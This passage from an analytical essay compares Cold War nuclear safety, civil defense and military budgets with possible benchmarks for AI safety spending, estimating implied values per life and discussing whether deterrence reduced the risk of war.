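A range of 2 to 32 percent is too wide to give much guidance. A developer that spends $10 billion a year could meet the benchmark with $200 million or fall short of it with $3 billion, depending on how one classifies early-warning satellites.

The nuclear share is uncertain, and there is no sound figure for AI safety spending to compare it with. AI developers do not usually report safety spending separately, and the boundary would be hard to draw, because training a model to follow instructions can make it both safer and easier to sell. OpenAI made the best-known public commitment in July 2023, when it promised to devote, over four years, a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to controlling AI systems much smarter than people. *Fortune* reported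 in May 2024 that the team responsible had never received that share, and OpenAI disbanded the team that month. Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, that amount would have become a smaller share of its computing power as the total grew quickly.

The share spent on safety can also mislead when a program's size changes. The Department of Energy asked for 11 percent more for its three security programs in fiscal 2027 than Congress had provided in regular appropriations for 2026. Yet their share of the weapons budget would fall from 8.9 to 7.3 percent, because the department wants to expand production of plutonium cores and other components much faster. Congress may not agree. The Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* reports that a House bill would give the agency that runs the program 17 percent less than it requested.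 A country could raise its safety share by cutting production while keeping safety spending constant, which might well make it safer. It could also reach the same share by buying more guards for a larger arsenal.

A more basic objection is that some of the most effective safety measures cost very little. Ending airborne alert stopped the flights that had led to the accidents at Palomares and Thule, and it saved fuel. The House Armed Services Committee's panel described the system of strong and weak links as "relatively simple and inexpensive" and said that giving safety a higher priority need not enlarge the nuclear weapons program. Five years later, *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, by the Los Alamos Study Group, a critic of the weapons laboratories, argued that retiring old weapons had resolved many of the panel's concerns, and that retiring more weapons and changing how the military deployed them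 were the simplest ways to reduce the remaining risk.

Other safety measures reduce military performance instead of requiring money. In 1983 officials chose conventional explosive for the W88, a warhead for the Navy's Trident II missile. According to the panel, insensitive explosive would have meant carrying seven warheads per missile instead of eight, losing perhaps 10 percent of the range, or accepting a somewhat smaller yield. A safer propellant in the missile's third stage would have reduced the range by less than 4 percent. None of these losses would have appeared in a budget as safety spending. In May 1990, after officials had found problems with the W88, the Los Angeles Times (1990) quoted Defense Secretary Dick Cheney calling it safe "when properly and safely deployed". That December, the panel concluded that there was too little data for a credible analysis of whether the missile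 and its warhead met modern safety standards. The Navy kept the W88, which still uses conventional explosive.

Yet cheap fixes were available for years before the military adopted them. An earlier government review found that officials had identified ways to make existing weapons safer by 1973 but did not start modifying the weapons until 1984. By early 1990, only 52 percent of the stockpile had the modern strong and weak links, and 25 percent had insensitive explosive. The program for upgrading old weapons had a limited budget, in which new weapons took priority. A protected sum for safety might have shortened the delay, so budgets can matter even when fixes are cheap.

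The panel put more emphasis on who could insist on a fix. The military service that used a weapon chaired the groups that reviewed its safety, and most members of those groups reported to that service. The panel proposed independent teams that would look for flaws in each weapon and could go directly to senior officials when they disagreed with the designers. It also wanted to require designers to show that a weapon was safe, instead of leaving critics to show that it was dangerous. These changes would have cost very little compared with the arsenal, so a developer that made similar ones would get almost no credit under a benchmark based on budget shares.

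## Cold War civil defense spending per person

Civil defense protects people when deterrence and safeguards have both failed. It is a simpler benchmark than the arsenal or missile defense because its main purpose is to keep civilians alive and its cost is easy to divide by the number of people it covers. The Heritage Foundation's *The New Case for Civil Defense* (1984) put US civil defense spending at only about 80 cents per person for 1985.

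### What presidents requested and what Congress provided

Published figures for civil defense spending often disagree because some are requests and others are appropriations. Most of the figures below come from *American Civil Defense 1945* (Blanchard, 1985), a history written for the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). Those for 1980 and 1985 come from the Heritage Foundation. The last column shows each year's spending in 2025 dollars, adjusted using consumer prices.

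| Fiscal year | Requested | Appropriated | Per person | Per person, 2025 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1951–53, yearly average | over $500 million | $50 million | 32 cents | $3.85 |
| 1962 | $312 million | at least $208 million | at least $1.11 | at least $11.85 |
| 1963 | $695 million | about half the 1962 sum | at least 55 cents | at least $5.75 |
| 1969 | $77 million | $61 million | 30 cents | $2.60 |
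| 1970–74, yearly average | $74 million in 1971 | about $80 million | 38 cents | $2.85 |
| 1977 | $76 million | $87 million | 40 cents | $2.10 |
| 1980 | no real growth | $95 million | 42 cents | $1.65 |
| 1983 | $252 million | $148 million | 63 cents | $2.05 |
| 1985 | $355 million in the 1982 plan | $190 million | 80 cents | $2.40 |

The gap between the civil defense funding requested and the amount Congress provided was widest at the start. For fiscal 1952, Truman (1951) requested $535 million and Congress provided $75 million. Over the decade before Kennedy's shelter program, spending averaged 34 cents per person a year, according to Time's *All Out Against Fallout*.

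Accounts of the 1962 peak in US civil defense spending differ by a factor of three. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, Kennedy asked for $207.6 million on top of $104.2 million, and Congress approved all of the additional money, so the 1962 total was between $208 million and $312 million. The Heritage Foundation's figure of almost $750 million is in 1983 dollars. It equals about $227 million in 1962 dollars, which is within that range. The Heritage figure is easy to confuse with the $695 million Kennedy requested for 1963, but that request was in dollars of the time, and Congress refused most of it.

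The 1985 figure is less certain than it looks. The Los Angeles Times article *Proposed 40% Reduction in Civil Defense Budget* (1985) gives $181 million, or 76 cents per person, and reports that the White House budget office wanted to cut it to $119 million the next year.

### The plans they turned down

The first civil defense agency asked for $403 million in March 1951 and received less than $32 million. The request included $250 million to find, improve and build shelters in likely target cities. When House appropriators asked how the agency chose such a round number, an official answered that a massive job lay ahead and this seemed a good start. Nobody from the agency could say how many lives the money would save. The agency's director, Millard Caldwell, had also said that a comprehensive system would cost $300 billion, close to a year's national output. He had made the estimate off the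 top of his head, for a program the agency never meant to request, but members of Congress kept citing it as the price of a merely adequate one.

Hydrogen bombs then changed what civil defense had to do. The Soviet test of 1953 persuaded officials that cities could not be saved and should be evacuated. A US test in March 1954 showed that fallout, the radioactive dust from an explosion near the ground, could kill people across thousands of square miles, so evacuees would need shelter too. One plan was to dig trenches beside the highways and cover them with tarpaper. Fallout loses most of its radioactivity within days, and people behind enough concrete or earth can wait out the worst of it. Fallout shelters are therefore much cheaper than blast shelters.

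By 1957 the civil defense agency wanted $32 billion for shelters. President Eisenhower appointed the Gaither Committee to study the idea, and it recommended spending $25 billion over several years on fallout shelters for the whole country. That was about $145 per person, or nearly $1,700 in 2025 dollars. The committee expected the shelters to prevent almost half the casualties of a nuclear war, and it found no other defense likely to save more lives for the same money.

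A rough implied value per life shows how good the offer was on those claims. A congressional committee estimated in 1959 that an attack would kill 50 million Americans, according to the Air & Space Forces Association's *Fear of Fallout* (2014). If the shelters saved half of them, lasted 20 years, and faced a 1 percent yearly chance of war, they would be needed with a probability of 18 percent:

$25 billion / (0.18 × 25 million) ≈ $5,500 per life

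That is about $63,000 in 2025 dollars, excluding upkeep. Eisenhower declined. He wanted balanced budgets, he was trying to ease tensions with the Soviet Union, and he must have known that Congress would resist.

In 1958, Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, proposed starting with a cheaper program, which would spend about $500 million on radiation meters, a search for shelter in existing buildings, research and planning. Kahn thought it was a mistake to treat every nuclear war as the end of the country. In his 1960 book *On Thermonuclear War*, he compared outcomes ranging from 2 million to 160 million American deaths, and guessed that economic recovery would take one year in the mildest case and a century in the worst. If he was right, a civil defense program could be worth having even if tens of millions of Americans still died.

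Kennedy's program resembled Kahn's more than the Gaither Committee's. The government surveyed existing buildings, marked those that offered protection and stocked them with food and water. Kennedy told Congress that civil defense could not deter an attack but justified it as insurance against an irrational attack, a miscalculation or an accident. An Army official testified in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Continuing Certain Civil Defense Authorities* (1968) that by April 1968 the survey had found space for 172 million people, and the government had stocked enough supplies to keep 85 million alive for eight days.

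The Pentagon believed that the existing shelters would save 18 to 30 million lives in an attack, according to GAO's *Activities and Status of Civil Defense in the United States* (1971), an audit for Congress. Based on the appropriations above, the federal government had spent less than $2 billion on all civil defense since 1951. Even if all of that money had gone to the shelters, they would have cost only $65 to $110 for each life they would save in an attack.

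The same audit shows why that estimate may be too generous. The major cities had 2.5 shelter spaces per resident, while the rest of the country had fewer than 0.4. Most of the spaces were therefore where an explosion was most likely to destroy them, since fallout shelters give little protection from blast. The civil defense office had ignored likely targets when it set priorities and treated the whole country as equally vulnerable. Many of the spaces were also in downtown buildings that would be nearly empty at night.

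To fill the gaps, Kennedy wanted to pay schools, hospitals and other nonprofit institutions to build shelters, and to put more in federal buildings. In August 1962 the Senate voted 68 to 14 to keep $93.8 million for shelters in government buildings, according to Voteview's *87th Congress > Senate > Vote 360*, but Congress never passed the law the new programs needed. A House subcommittee held long hearings on the bill in 1963. Most members began as skeptics but changed their minds and helped pass it in the House. Albert Thomas, who controlled civil defense money in the House, remained opposed. "We're not building any fallout shelters, period," he said, and his subcommittee cut that year's request from $347 million to $88 million. The Senate shelved the bill in 1964, when President Johnson's staff would not confirm that he wanted it.

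### Crisis relocation

With no money for new shelters, officials went back to evacuation. Under crisis relocation, which the Pentagon adopted in 1975, people in likely target areas would move to safer counties during the days or weeks of tension that planners expected before a war. The plan was cheap because it mainly required planning in peacetime and left most of the building and stocking until a crisis. Kahn and other supporters of civil defense had warned Johnson in 1966 that relying on last-minute preparation was "a dangerous illusion", because a president might find such preparation too provocative or alarming to order.

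In 1978 President Carter approved a seven-year program costing $2 billion, and in 1982 President Reagan proposed one costing $4.2 billion. Reagan's plan averaged about $2.50 per person a year, but $2.4 billion of the total was scheduled for the last two years. The Heritage Foundation claimed that civil defense would save tens of millions of lives. If Reagan's plan would save 20 million people in a war, and the chance of war were 1 percent a year, it would prevent an expected 200,000 deaths a year at $3,000 each.

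Congress provided $147.9 million for civil defense for 1983 and $169 million for 1984, although FEMA had asked for over $250 million each year (GAO 1984). House appropriators wrote that they supported more civil defense but did not believe relocation would work. They had reason to doubt it, since even in 1990 the plans would have sent 45,400 people from Fairfax County, Virginia, to Greenbrier County, West Virginia, a five-hour drive away. The evacuees would have more than doubled Greenbrier's population, and nobody had set aside food or shelter for them.

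### The Soviet program

The Soviet Union appeared to take civil defense far more seriously than the United States. A separate branch of its defense ministry ran the program with about 100,000 full-time staff. The Heritage Foundation put the cost at $2 billion to $3 billion a year, or $7 to $11 per person, roughly ten times the American figure. In 1976 the Pentagon's civil defense chief had also claimed a ratio of ten to one, with Soviet spending at over $1 billion a year (*Big budget for Soviet shelters*, The Press, 1976).

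These are dollar equivalents, which estimate what a Soviet program would cost if the United States ran it. The CIA's *Comparison of US and USSR Civil Defense Programs* (1969) shows how much the conversion can matter. The Soviet government spent about 100 million rubles a year on compulsory training for more than 10 million people. That was about $110 million at the official exchange rate, but the CIA thought a US version could cost $1.2 billion because Americans might expect some payment for their time. The higher figure has some merit, since the trainees' time was a real cost to Soviet society, but it does not measure what Soviet leaders chose to spend, which is what revealed valuation depends on.

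In rubles, the CIA could say only that the whole Soviet program cost more than 150 million a year and less than two or three times that. At the official exchange rate, this comes to between 70 cents and $2 per person, compared with 30 cents in the United States. Soviet spending per person was still higher, perhaps two to seven times as high.

It is also unclear how much protection the money bought. In 1969 the CIA found that the Soviet Union had fewer usable shelters than the United States, had not stocked them on any large scale, and was building apartment blocks without basements. By 1978 the agency thought that a week or more of preparation could limit Soviet deaths to the low tens of millions. Estimates of the share of essential workers with shelter places ranged from 6 to 48 percent.

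### Costs that fall on builders and owners

Government budgets also understate civil defense spending in countries that make property owners pay for it. Since the 1960s Switzerland has required shelters in new homes, and it now has about 9 million shelter places, roughly one for every resident. Owners who don't build one pay a fee, which the government raised to 1,400 francs per missing place from 2026. Spread over 50 years, that is 28 francs per person a year, none of which appears as defense spending. Sweden has places for about 7 million of its 10.6 million people. It required shelters in many new buildings until 2002, and owners still have to keep them in working order.

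Russia's invasion of Ukraine has brought civil defense back to Europe, with much larger budgets per person than the United States ever had. Sweden is adding more than 35 billion kronor for civil defense between 2025 and 2030, or over $50 per person a year. A Polish law in force since January 2025 requires spending at least 0.3 percent of GDP on civil protection and civil defense each year, or about $80 per person. Since January 2026, developers of many new buildings in Poland have had to design basements and underground garages so that they can serve as temporary shelter. Norway decided in 2025 to bring back a shelter requirement for large new buildings.

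Germany has only about 580 public shelters left, with room for half a percent of the population. In June 2025 the head of its civil protection office said the country needed at least €10 billion over four years, about €30 per person a year. These programs also pay for hospitals, power supplies, warning systems and disaster relief, so only part of the money is comparable with the old American shelter budgets. After adjusting for inflation, even a tenth of the Polish figure would be more than three times the 1985 figure of 80 cents.

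### What 80 cents implies

The implied value per life is the yearly cost per person divided by the reduction in that person's yearly risk of death. If the yearly chance of war is 1 percent and civil defense raises a person's chance of surviving it by 10 percentage points, spending 80 cents a year cuts that person's yearly risk of death by 0.01 × 0.10, or 1 in 1,000. The implied value per life is then $0.80 / 0.001 = $800.

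Both assumptions are uncertain. The table uses the three working values given earlier for the yearly chance that nuclear weapons kill more than 10 million people. These values come from recent judgments about wars anywhere in the world, so the chance of an attack on the United States would be lower. The results are in 1985 dollars, and multiplying by three converts them to 2025 dollars.

| Yearly chance of war | Gain of 10 points | Gain of 1 point | Gain of 0.1 points |
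|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $800 | $8,000 | $80,000 |
| 0.24% | $3,300 | $33,000 | $330,000 |
| 0.05% | $16,000 | $160,000 | $1.6 million |

The highest result is about $4.8 million in 2025 dollars, a third of the Transportation Department's $14.2 million. At a 1 percent chance of war, the 1985 program would have met the department's standard if it could save about 4,000 people out of 238 million. The right value for 1985 would be lower because people had less income to spend on safety, but even a third of the department's figure would raise the number it needed to save to only about 12,000.

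The $800 is only a minimum, since a government that buys protection at that price may value a life far more highly. The spending Congress refused is more informative because it sets a maximum. For 1983, Congress refused $104 million of FEMA's request. If that money would have raised survival by one percentage point, it would have prevented about 23,000 expected deaths a year, at $4,500 each, assuming a 1 percent annual chance of war. Anyone who accepted those assumptions and still refused must have valued an American life at less than $4,500. The same reasoning applied to the Gaither plan gives a maximum of $5,500 for Eisenhower, in the dollars of his time.

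### Why the figure was so low

It is hard to believe that American leaders placed so low a value on lives. Most householders did not buy shelters either, even for their own families. By one estimate there were about 200,000 shelters in 1965, one for every 266 households. Some cost over $4,000, roughly the median income in 1960. Under the same assumptions as before (a 1 percent annual chance of war, a 10-point gain in the chance of survival and 20 years of use), a $4,000 shelter for a family of average size cost about $67,000 per expected life saved, and a $400 shelter would have cost $6,700. The $4,000 shelter was arguably a poor buy at the incomes of the time. But few people would knowingly refuse to pay $6,700 to save a family member, so most householders probably doubted that war would come or that a shelter would help, or never thought it through.

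Doubts in Congress about the effectiveness of civil defense are well documented. Thomas said large cities could not be evacuated in less than two weeks, and he liked to quote a mayor of Hamburg who had told him that the best place to be in an air raid was outdoors. Blanchard replies that every government study of civil defense in the period found it could save tens of millions of lives. Those studies came largely from the agencies that ran or supervised the program, but the skeptics who heard the evidence at length in 1963 changed their minds. Doubt alone would also probably have had to be extreme to explain the low spending. At a 1 percent chance of war, even a gain of 0.1 percentage points in survival implies a value per life of only $80,000.

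Opponents also argued that shelters would make war more likely, a worry that needs much less to go wrong. A government protecting its cities might look as if it were preparing to strike first, and the other side might then be tempted to fire early in a crisis. Suppose that war would kill half the population without civil defense and 40 percent with it. If the program raised the yearly chance of war from 1 percent to 1.25 percent, it would save nobody on average:

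0.01 × 0.50 = 0.0125 × 0.40

Nobody could measure a change that small. Fear of provocation probably influenced policy around the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, when both superpowers in effect accepted their own vulnerability. Critics of Reagan's plan also argued that it was provocative, saying it was part of a strategy for fighting a nuclear war. But Congress refused about 90 percent of the civil defense funding President Truman requested, long before anyone had built a doctrine on mutual vulnerability.

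A preference for deterrence explains more of the record. Under Eisenhower the military relied on the threat of massive retaliation, and many officers thought of shelters as a new Maginot Line. In the 1940s military leaders had refused to take on civil defense because they feared it would cut into their budgets. Even the Gaither Committee put missiles and bombers ahead of shelters. Refusing shelters was consistent with placing a high value on life if another dollar spent on the arsenal prevented more deaths than a dollar spent on shelters. But in 1964 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told Congress that fallout shelters would save more lives per dollar than additional offensive or defensive weapons. He then approved smaller and smaller requests for shelters. Blanchard suspects that McNamara praised them mainly to delay a missile defense he did not want, by insisting that shelters come first.

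Carter's 1978 directive stated that civil defense contributed to deterrence, on the theory that Soviet leaders would be less able to threaten a country whose people could survive. If the preference for deterrence had been the decisive reason for low civil defense budgets, they should then have risen, but spending reached its lowest point in constant dollars two years later.

These readings all assume that somebody weighed the purpose of civil defense against its cost. *Armageddon Insurance* (Geist, 2019), which compares the US and Soviet programs using archives in both countries, attributes nuclear policy in Washington and Moscow to power struggles between institutions pursuing their own narrow interests. That would explain the difference between the two countries even if Soviet leaders cared no more about their citizens. The defense ministry ran the Soviet program, while the American one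 passed through a series of weak agencies, several of them led by former governors with little or no background in the subject. *Our Missing Shield* (Yoshpe, 1981), another history written for FEMA, lists many obstacles to civil defense and ranks the indifference of presidents and Congress as the greatest. Yoshpe may have been inclined to blame those who funded the agency he worked for, but the budgets fit both his account and Geist's. If either is right, spending 80 cents per person is poor evidence of how much the government valued a life.

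The clearest case is from 1961 and 1962. At the height of the Berlin crisis, Congress approved all the supplemental funding Kennedy requested. Within a year the crisis had passed, public interest had fallen almost to its old level, and appropriators cut the money in half. Defending the program, Kennedy wrote that nothing in the Pentagon's studies since the previous year's decisions justified changing it.

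## Why a defense budget cannot easily be assigned to one catastrophe

Most military spending serves several purposes, unlike the 80 cents per person that the United States spent each year on civil defense, which had one main purpose. A bomber can be kept ready for nuclear war one year and used to drop conventional bombs in a regional war the next. A single aircraft carrier can be used to reassure an ally, protect shipping and prepare for a war with China. The cost of a force that serves several purposes at once is a joint cost, so anyone who compares defense with spending on another catastrophe has to decide how much of it to count. Even if they divided the budget correctly, they would not know what effect the spending had, because nobody observes the wars that a force prevented.

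### Dividing a joint cost

An analyst can assign a mission the full cost of every system it uses, a share of that cost, or only the money the government would save by dropping the mission. The last is usually best for a benchmark because it estimates how much less a country would spend if a particular danger disappeared.

About 25,000 US warheads, more than a third of all those built, were for fighters, artillery and ships that also fought conventionally. The Pentagon kept no separate accounts for the two roles, so *Atomic Audit* assumed that 15 percent of spending on general-purpose forces was nuclear. That share came to $1.2 trillion, and each additional five percentage points would have added $400 billion. Schwartz quotes another analyst who thought it reasonable to assume that more than half of the general-purpose budget was nuclear-related between 1953 and 1960. Both figures are assumptions,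 and budget records cannot show which is closer to the true share.

CBO also counts only part of the cost of some systems in its ten-year projections. It counts all of the cost of the B-2 bomber but only 25 percent of the cost of the B-52 and the new B-21. It chose 25 percent after talking to operational personnel and studying the Air Force's structure. It counts half the cost of low-orbit warning satellites, which can also track targets for missile defense. At full cost, bombers would account for $149 billion of the 2025–2034 projection instead of $65 billion. The total would rise by only about 10 percent, from $946 billion to $1,040 billion, because most of the money goes to systems with no conventional role.

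CBO's *Approaches for Managing the Costs of U.S. Nuclear Forces, 2017 to 2046* (2017) has enough detail to apply all three rules to the same aircraft. Over 30 years, the nuclear-capable bombers and their nuclear weapons would cost $266 billion in 2017 dollars, or $127 billion under the 25 percent rule. Taking nuclear weapons off both the bombers and shorter-range tactical aircraft would save $71 billion, or $42 billion if the tactical aircraft kept theirs. The table compares the bombers with land-based missiles and submarines. The last column assumes the change takes effect with the next generation of weapons.

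| Force | Full cost | CBO's share rule | Saved by dropping the nuclear mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombers | $266 billion | $127 billion | $42 billion |
| Land-based missiles | $149 billion | $149 billion | $120 billion |
| Submarines | $313 billion | $313 billion | $222 billion |

Estimates of how much of the bombers' cost belongs to the nuclear mission vary by a factor of six. The $42 billion saving from dropping that mission depends on a guess that the Air Force would then buy 80 B-21s instead of 100. If it still bought 100, the saving would be roughly the $28 billion from cancelling a new nuclear cruise missile and its warhead, about a tenth of the bombers' full cost. The missiles and submarines have only a nuclear mission, so most of their cost would disappear without it. Much of the rest is the cost of running the existing ones until they retire.

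The avoided costs of separate purposes may not add up to the total cost. Suppose a $1 billion satellite both warns of attack and guides interceptors, and either job alone would justify launching it. Dropping just one job would save nothing, so each has an avoided cost of zero, although the satellite costs $1 billion. Similarly, CBO assumed that spending on nuclear laboratories and command networks, about 36 percent of the total cost of nuclear forces, would stay the same whichever weapons the country gave up. Adding up the savings from giving up each weapon would therefore leave out that 36 percent.

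### Did nuclear weapons prevent a war?

The United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly, and defenders of the arsenal often credit it with this. One way to test the claim is to ask how surprising the peace would be if nuclear weapons had made no difference. Over the last few centuries, there have been about two wars between great powers per century, or a 2 percent chance each year. If that rate had continued after 1945, the probability of reaching 2022 without one would be

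0.98^77 = 0.21

*How likely is World War III?* (Clare, 2022) cites this 21 percent chance to argue against the political scientist Bear Braumoeller, who saw no evidence that peace had become more durable. The figure makes the long peace somewhat surprising if the yearly risk of war never changed. But the chance would have been 46 percent if the risk had halved and 86 percent if it had fallen by nine-tenths, so the record favors even a very large fall over no change by only about four to one. Statistical models in *A statistical look at the probability of future major wars* (2018) imply that the peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years to count as a significant trend.

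Even if the risk did fall, nuclear weapons may not be the reason. The political scientist John Mueller argued in 1988 that they were essentially irrelevant to the postwar peace. In his view, the Second World War had already shown both superpowers how terrible a major war would be, both had emerged with more to protect than to gain, and Soviet doctrine favored revolution and subversion over a direct attack on the West. He compared adding nuclear weapons to moving people from the fifth floor to the fiftieth, which changes little because few people who are content with life would jump from a fifth-floor window anyway. In a 1989 book, he suggested that developed countries were giving up major war much as they had given up dueling and slavery.

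Robert Jervis, another political scientist, replied that leaders can hope to win a conventional war quickly and with bearable losses, but not a war against an enemy that can retaliate with nuclear weapons. German leaders had such hopes in 1914 and again in 1940, and the memory of the first war did not prevent the second. This is a good answer to the comparison with the window, because people who start wars usually don't expect a disaster.

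Several causes could also have worked together. Clare thinks that deterrence gave great powers more to lose from war, while globalization made peace more profitable. *Networks of Military Alliances, Wars, and International Trade* (2014) presents a mathematical model in which nuclear weapons alone cannot make a network of alliances stable, so trade or some other cause is needed to explain the peace. That result supports Mueller's view that other causes mattered, but it doesn't show that deterrence was irrelevant. *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (2013) notes that the arrival of nuclear weapons coincided with peace among the major powers, but this is a single period of history, and trade and alliances also changed during it.

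### Comparing pairs of countries

Political scientists have tried to get more cases by treating each pair of countries in each year as an observation. Rauchhaus (2009), in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, found that the odds of war fell steeply when both countries had nuclear weapons and rose when only one did. According to Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, the earlier work implied that two nuclear-armed countries were 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war. Bell and Miller (2013) traced the size of the effect to a computational error. Using a method they considered appropriate, they found that such pairs were not significantly less likely to go to war than pairs without nuclear weapons. They also pointed out that nuclear-armed countries have other reasons not to fight, since most of them are far apart and a conventional war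 between great powers would be very destructive.

*No paradox here?* (Bailo and Goldsmith, 2021) does not show that deterrence fails, because it has too few cases. It covers 44 pairs of nuclear-armed countries between 1954 and 2010, for a total of 1,115 yearly observations. If such pairs would have fought once in every thousand observations without nuclear weapons, researchers should expect about one war, with a one-in-three chance of none. India and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed, did fight over Kargil in 1999, with more than 1,000 deaths. With so few expected wars, it would be almost impossible to detect in the data even if nuclear weapons had halved the risk.

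The comparison group is also a problem, because most of the 13,813 pairs of countries without nuclear weapons, such as Tanzania and Turkey, had little reason to fight in the first place. On the index that Bailo and Goldsmith use, conflict averages 0.25 among nuclear-armed pairs and 0.01 among pairs without nuclear weapons. The weapons probably did not cause all of that difference, since countries with dangerous rivals have more reason to build them.

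Bailo and Goldsmith used a method called synthetic control, which combines several other pairs of countries to estimate how much conflict each pair of rivals would have had without nuclear weapons. They then compared this estimate with what happened, to test the stability-instability paradox, the theory that nuclear weapons deter nuclear war but make smaller conventional fights more likely. Only one of the three rivalries they studied (India and Pakistan, China and India, North Korea and the United States) fitted the theory.

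Close study of a single crisis has not settled the matter either. During the Kargil war, India chose not to send troops across the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir. The scholar S. Paul Kapur cites India's army chief, who said political leaders wanted international support. Sumit Ganguly argues that Pakistan's nuclear weapons were the main reason, but admits that no Indian leader had unambiguously said so in public. Bailo and Goldsmith think the available evidence cannot decide between the two explanations.

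Researchers still disagree about whether nuclear weapons deter conflict. *Does the bomb really embolden?* reanalyzes Bell and Miller's data, accounting for differences between pairs of countries that Bell and Miller had pooled, and reports a robust deterrent effect. *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb* (2026) calls the results of such studies mixed and argues that this is because they neglect indirect conflicts. It is reasonable to believe that deterrence prevented at least one war, but no study in this literature estimates the reduction in yearly risk precisely enough for a break-even calculation.

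### Whether the effect is positive

An arsenal can also make nuclear war more likely. Let a be the amount by which it lowers the yearly probability of a deliberate attack, and b the yearly probability of war that it adds through accidents, false alarms and escalation. The reduction in the formulas is then

d = a − b

If a nuclear arsenal adds more risk of nuclear war than it removes, preventing nuclear war cannot justify its cost, however highly we value each life. Nobody could launch on a false alarm without nuclear forces on alert. If Barrett and colleagues' median estimate of 0.9 percent a year for such launches is right, those forces must lower the chance of deliberate attack by more than 0.9 percentage points a year to reduce the overall risk. Schwartz objects similarly to the claim that nuclear weapons prevented war between the superpowers during the Cold War, since the forces on constant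 alert could easily have started the war they were supposed to prevent.

Experts disagree about whether even particular weapons raise or lower the risk of nuclear war. If the US gave up its land-based missiles, an enemy could destroy the more vulnerable US nuclear forces by hitting about 20 targets instead of 500. According to CBO's 2017 report, some analysts think this would weaken deterrence and could tempt an enemy to strike first. Others think the several hundred warheads on submarines at sea would deter an attack just as well. Experts also disagree about the new cruise missile. It would let bombers strike from a distance and along complicated routes, but former defense secretary William Perry wanted to cancel it because cruise missiles can arrive without warning and come in both nuclear and conventional versions. If Perry is right, spending $28 billion on the missile would increase the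 risk of nuclear war.

An adversary can also respond to a buildup by building more weapons, as it can with missile defense. Schwartz writes that US officials consistently failed to foresee how their buildup would lead the Soviet Union to do this. Such a response may cancel the original reduction in risk and increase the number of people a war would kill.

Measures that make nuclear forces more stable by removing the incentive to strike first, such as hiding missiles in submarines, could make conventional war more likely, and some of those wars might still escalate. *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager, 2024) finds in a mathematical model that this incentive greatly reduces the probability of conventional war, presumably because countries become more careful when any fight could turn nuclear.

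### What else the money buys

CBO estimates that nuclear forces account for 7.4 percent of the national defense funding planned for 2025, which implies total funding of about $890 billion. Much of the rest pays for forces that fight regional wars, defend allies and give the United States influence abroad. Military research has also produced technology with large civilian uses, such as satellite navigation.

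Nuclear forces have other purposes. As of 2017, the United States kept about 200 nuclear bombs in Europe, partly so that allies without their own could share in NATO's nuclear role. According to CBO, American security guarantees helped persuade several countries to abandon nuclear weapons programs. At home, poor rural communities came to depend on nuclear weapons factories, and Schwartz reports that local officials often played down the dangers to health and the environment.

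These benefits reduce the sum that a benchmark can assign to catastrophe. If C is the cost of a budget and B is the value of everything else it buys, the risk reduction needed to break even falls from C / (N × V) to

(C − B) / (N × V)

If preventing a death is worth $10 million, an $890 billion budget with no other benefits would have to prevent 89,000 expected deaths a year to justify its cost. If its other benefits were worth $800 billion, it would have to prevent only 9,000. If they were worth $890 billion or more, the budget would be justified even if it had no effect on catastrophic risk, and its size would not indicate how much the government values preventing a catastrophe.

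It is hard to estimate how much of a defense budget pays for benefits other than preventing catastrophe, partly because some of those benefits overlap with prevention. The US guarantee to defend Japan gives the United States influence in Asia, but it may also prevent a war and keep Japan from building nuclear weapons. Counting the whole alliance as a separate benefit would make the sum assigned to catastrophe too small. Jobs are easier to classify as a separate benefit, since a factory in a legislator's district employs the same number of people whether or not its product deters anyone.

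### Programs with one purpose

The total defense budget is still evidence of what a country can afford. A government that spends $890 billion on defense every year could probably find one percent of that, $8.9 billion, for AI safety if it wanted to. But claims about how much governments pay to prevent catastrophes have to be based on programs with a narrower purpose.

Civil defense spending is one of the easiest kinds to assign to one catastrophe. Engineers can measure how much radiation a shelter blocks without knowing what an enemy leader is thinking. An analyst still has to estimate the probability of war and how many people would reach shelter in time, and critics can still argue that shelters provoke an attack. A bomber fleet involves more unknowns, because the analyst must also decide what share of its cost to assign to that catastrophe and guess how the bombers affect an adversary's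 decisions.

Threat reduction, which secures or destroys weapons and dangerous materials, is similarly easy to compare. CBO leaves it out of the cost of nuclear forces, so the two sums do not overlap. Inspectors can count the missiles a program has destroyed and weigh the uranium it has removed, but neither figure measures how likely anyone was to use them. The effects can also be mixed. In the 1990s, critics complained that US aid for dismantling Soviet weapons freed Russian money for new ones. Land-based missiles also have a single mission and a fairly clear cost, which avoids the accounting problem, but their value still depends on deterrence.

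## Why defense planners rarely use probabilities

Pentagon planners choose a threat, work out what forces would defeat it, and compare the cost of different ways to provide them. Even for land-based nuclear missiles, whose cost is easy to assign because they have only one mission, planners do not decide how many to buy by estimating the chance of nuclear war and the deaths each missile prevents. A government that used the Pentagon's method for AI risk could avoid arguing about probabilities, but it would need another basis for deciding when it had spent enough.

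### From a scenario to a force

For nearly forty years, starting with Robert McNamara's term as defense secretary in the 1960s, planners sized forces to one or two very demanding wars. They expected that forces able to win those wars could also cope with smaller ones. Davis calls this the bounding-threat method in *Analytic Architecture for Capabilities-Based Planning, Mission-System Analysis, and Transformation*. It worked reasonably well while the Soviet Union was a threat on land, at sea, in the air and in space. After that threat ended, the Pentagon planned for two regional wars, against Iraq and North Korea. During the 1990s, planners assumed that both countries had larger forces than seemed likely.

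In 2001 the Pentagon adopted capabilities-based planning, which starts from missions that might arise in many different wars. One of Davis's examples is stopping an invading army within 100 kilometers, using only aircraft and missiles. Analysts vary the invader's speed, the number of armored vehicles the defenders must destroy to halt it, the time they need to suppress its air defenses, and the number and effectiveness of their aircraft. A force equivalent to 100 F-16 fighters succeeds only if almost everything goes well. Planners then look for improvements that would allow success in a wider range of circumstances.

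Davis thinks people exaggerate the difference between threat-based and capabilities-based planning, since both start from threats. He objects to relying on one or two fully specified wars. Neither approach requires a probability of war, although planners freely use probabilities for other questions, such as whether a missile will work or an attack will succeed.

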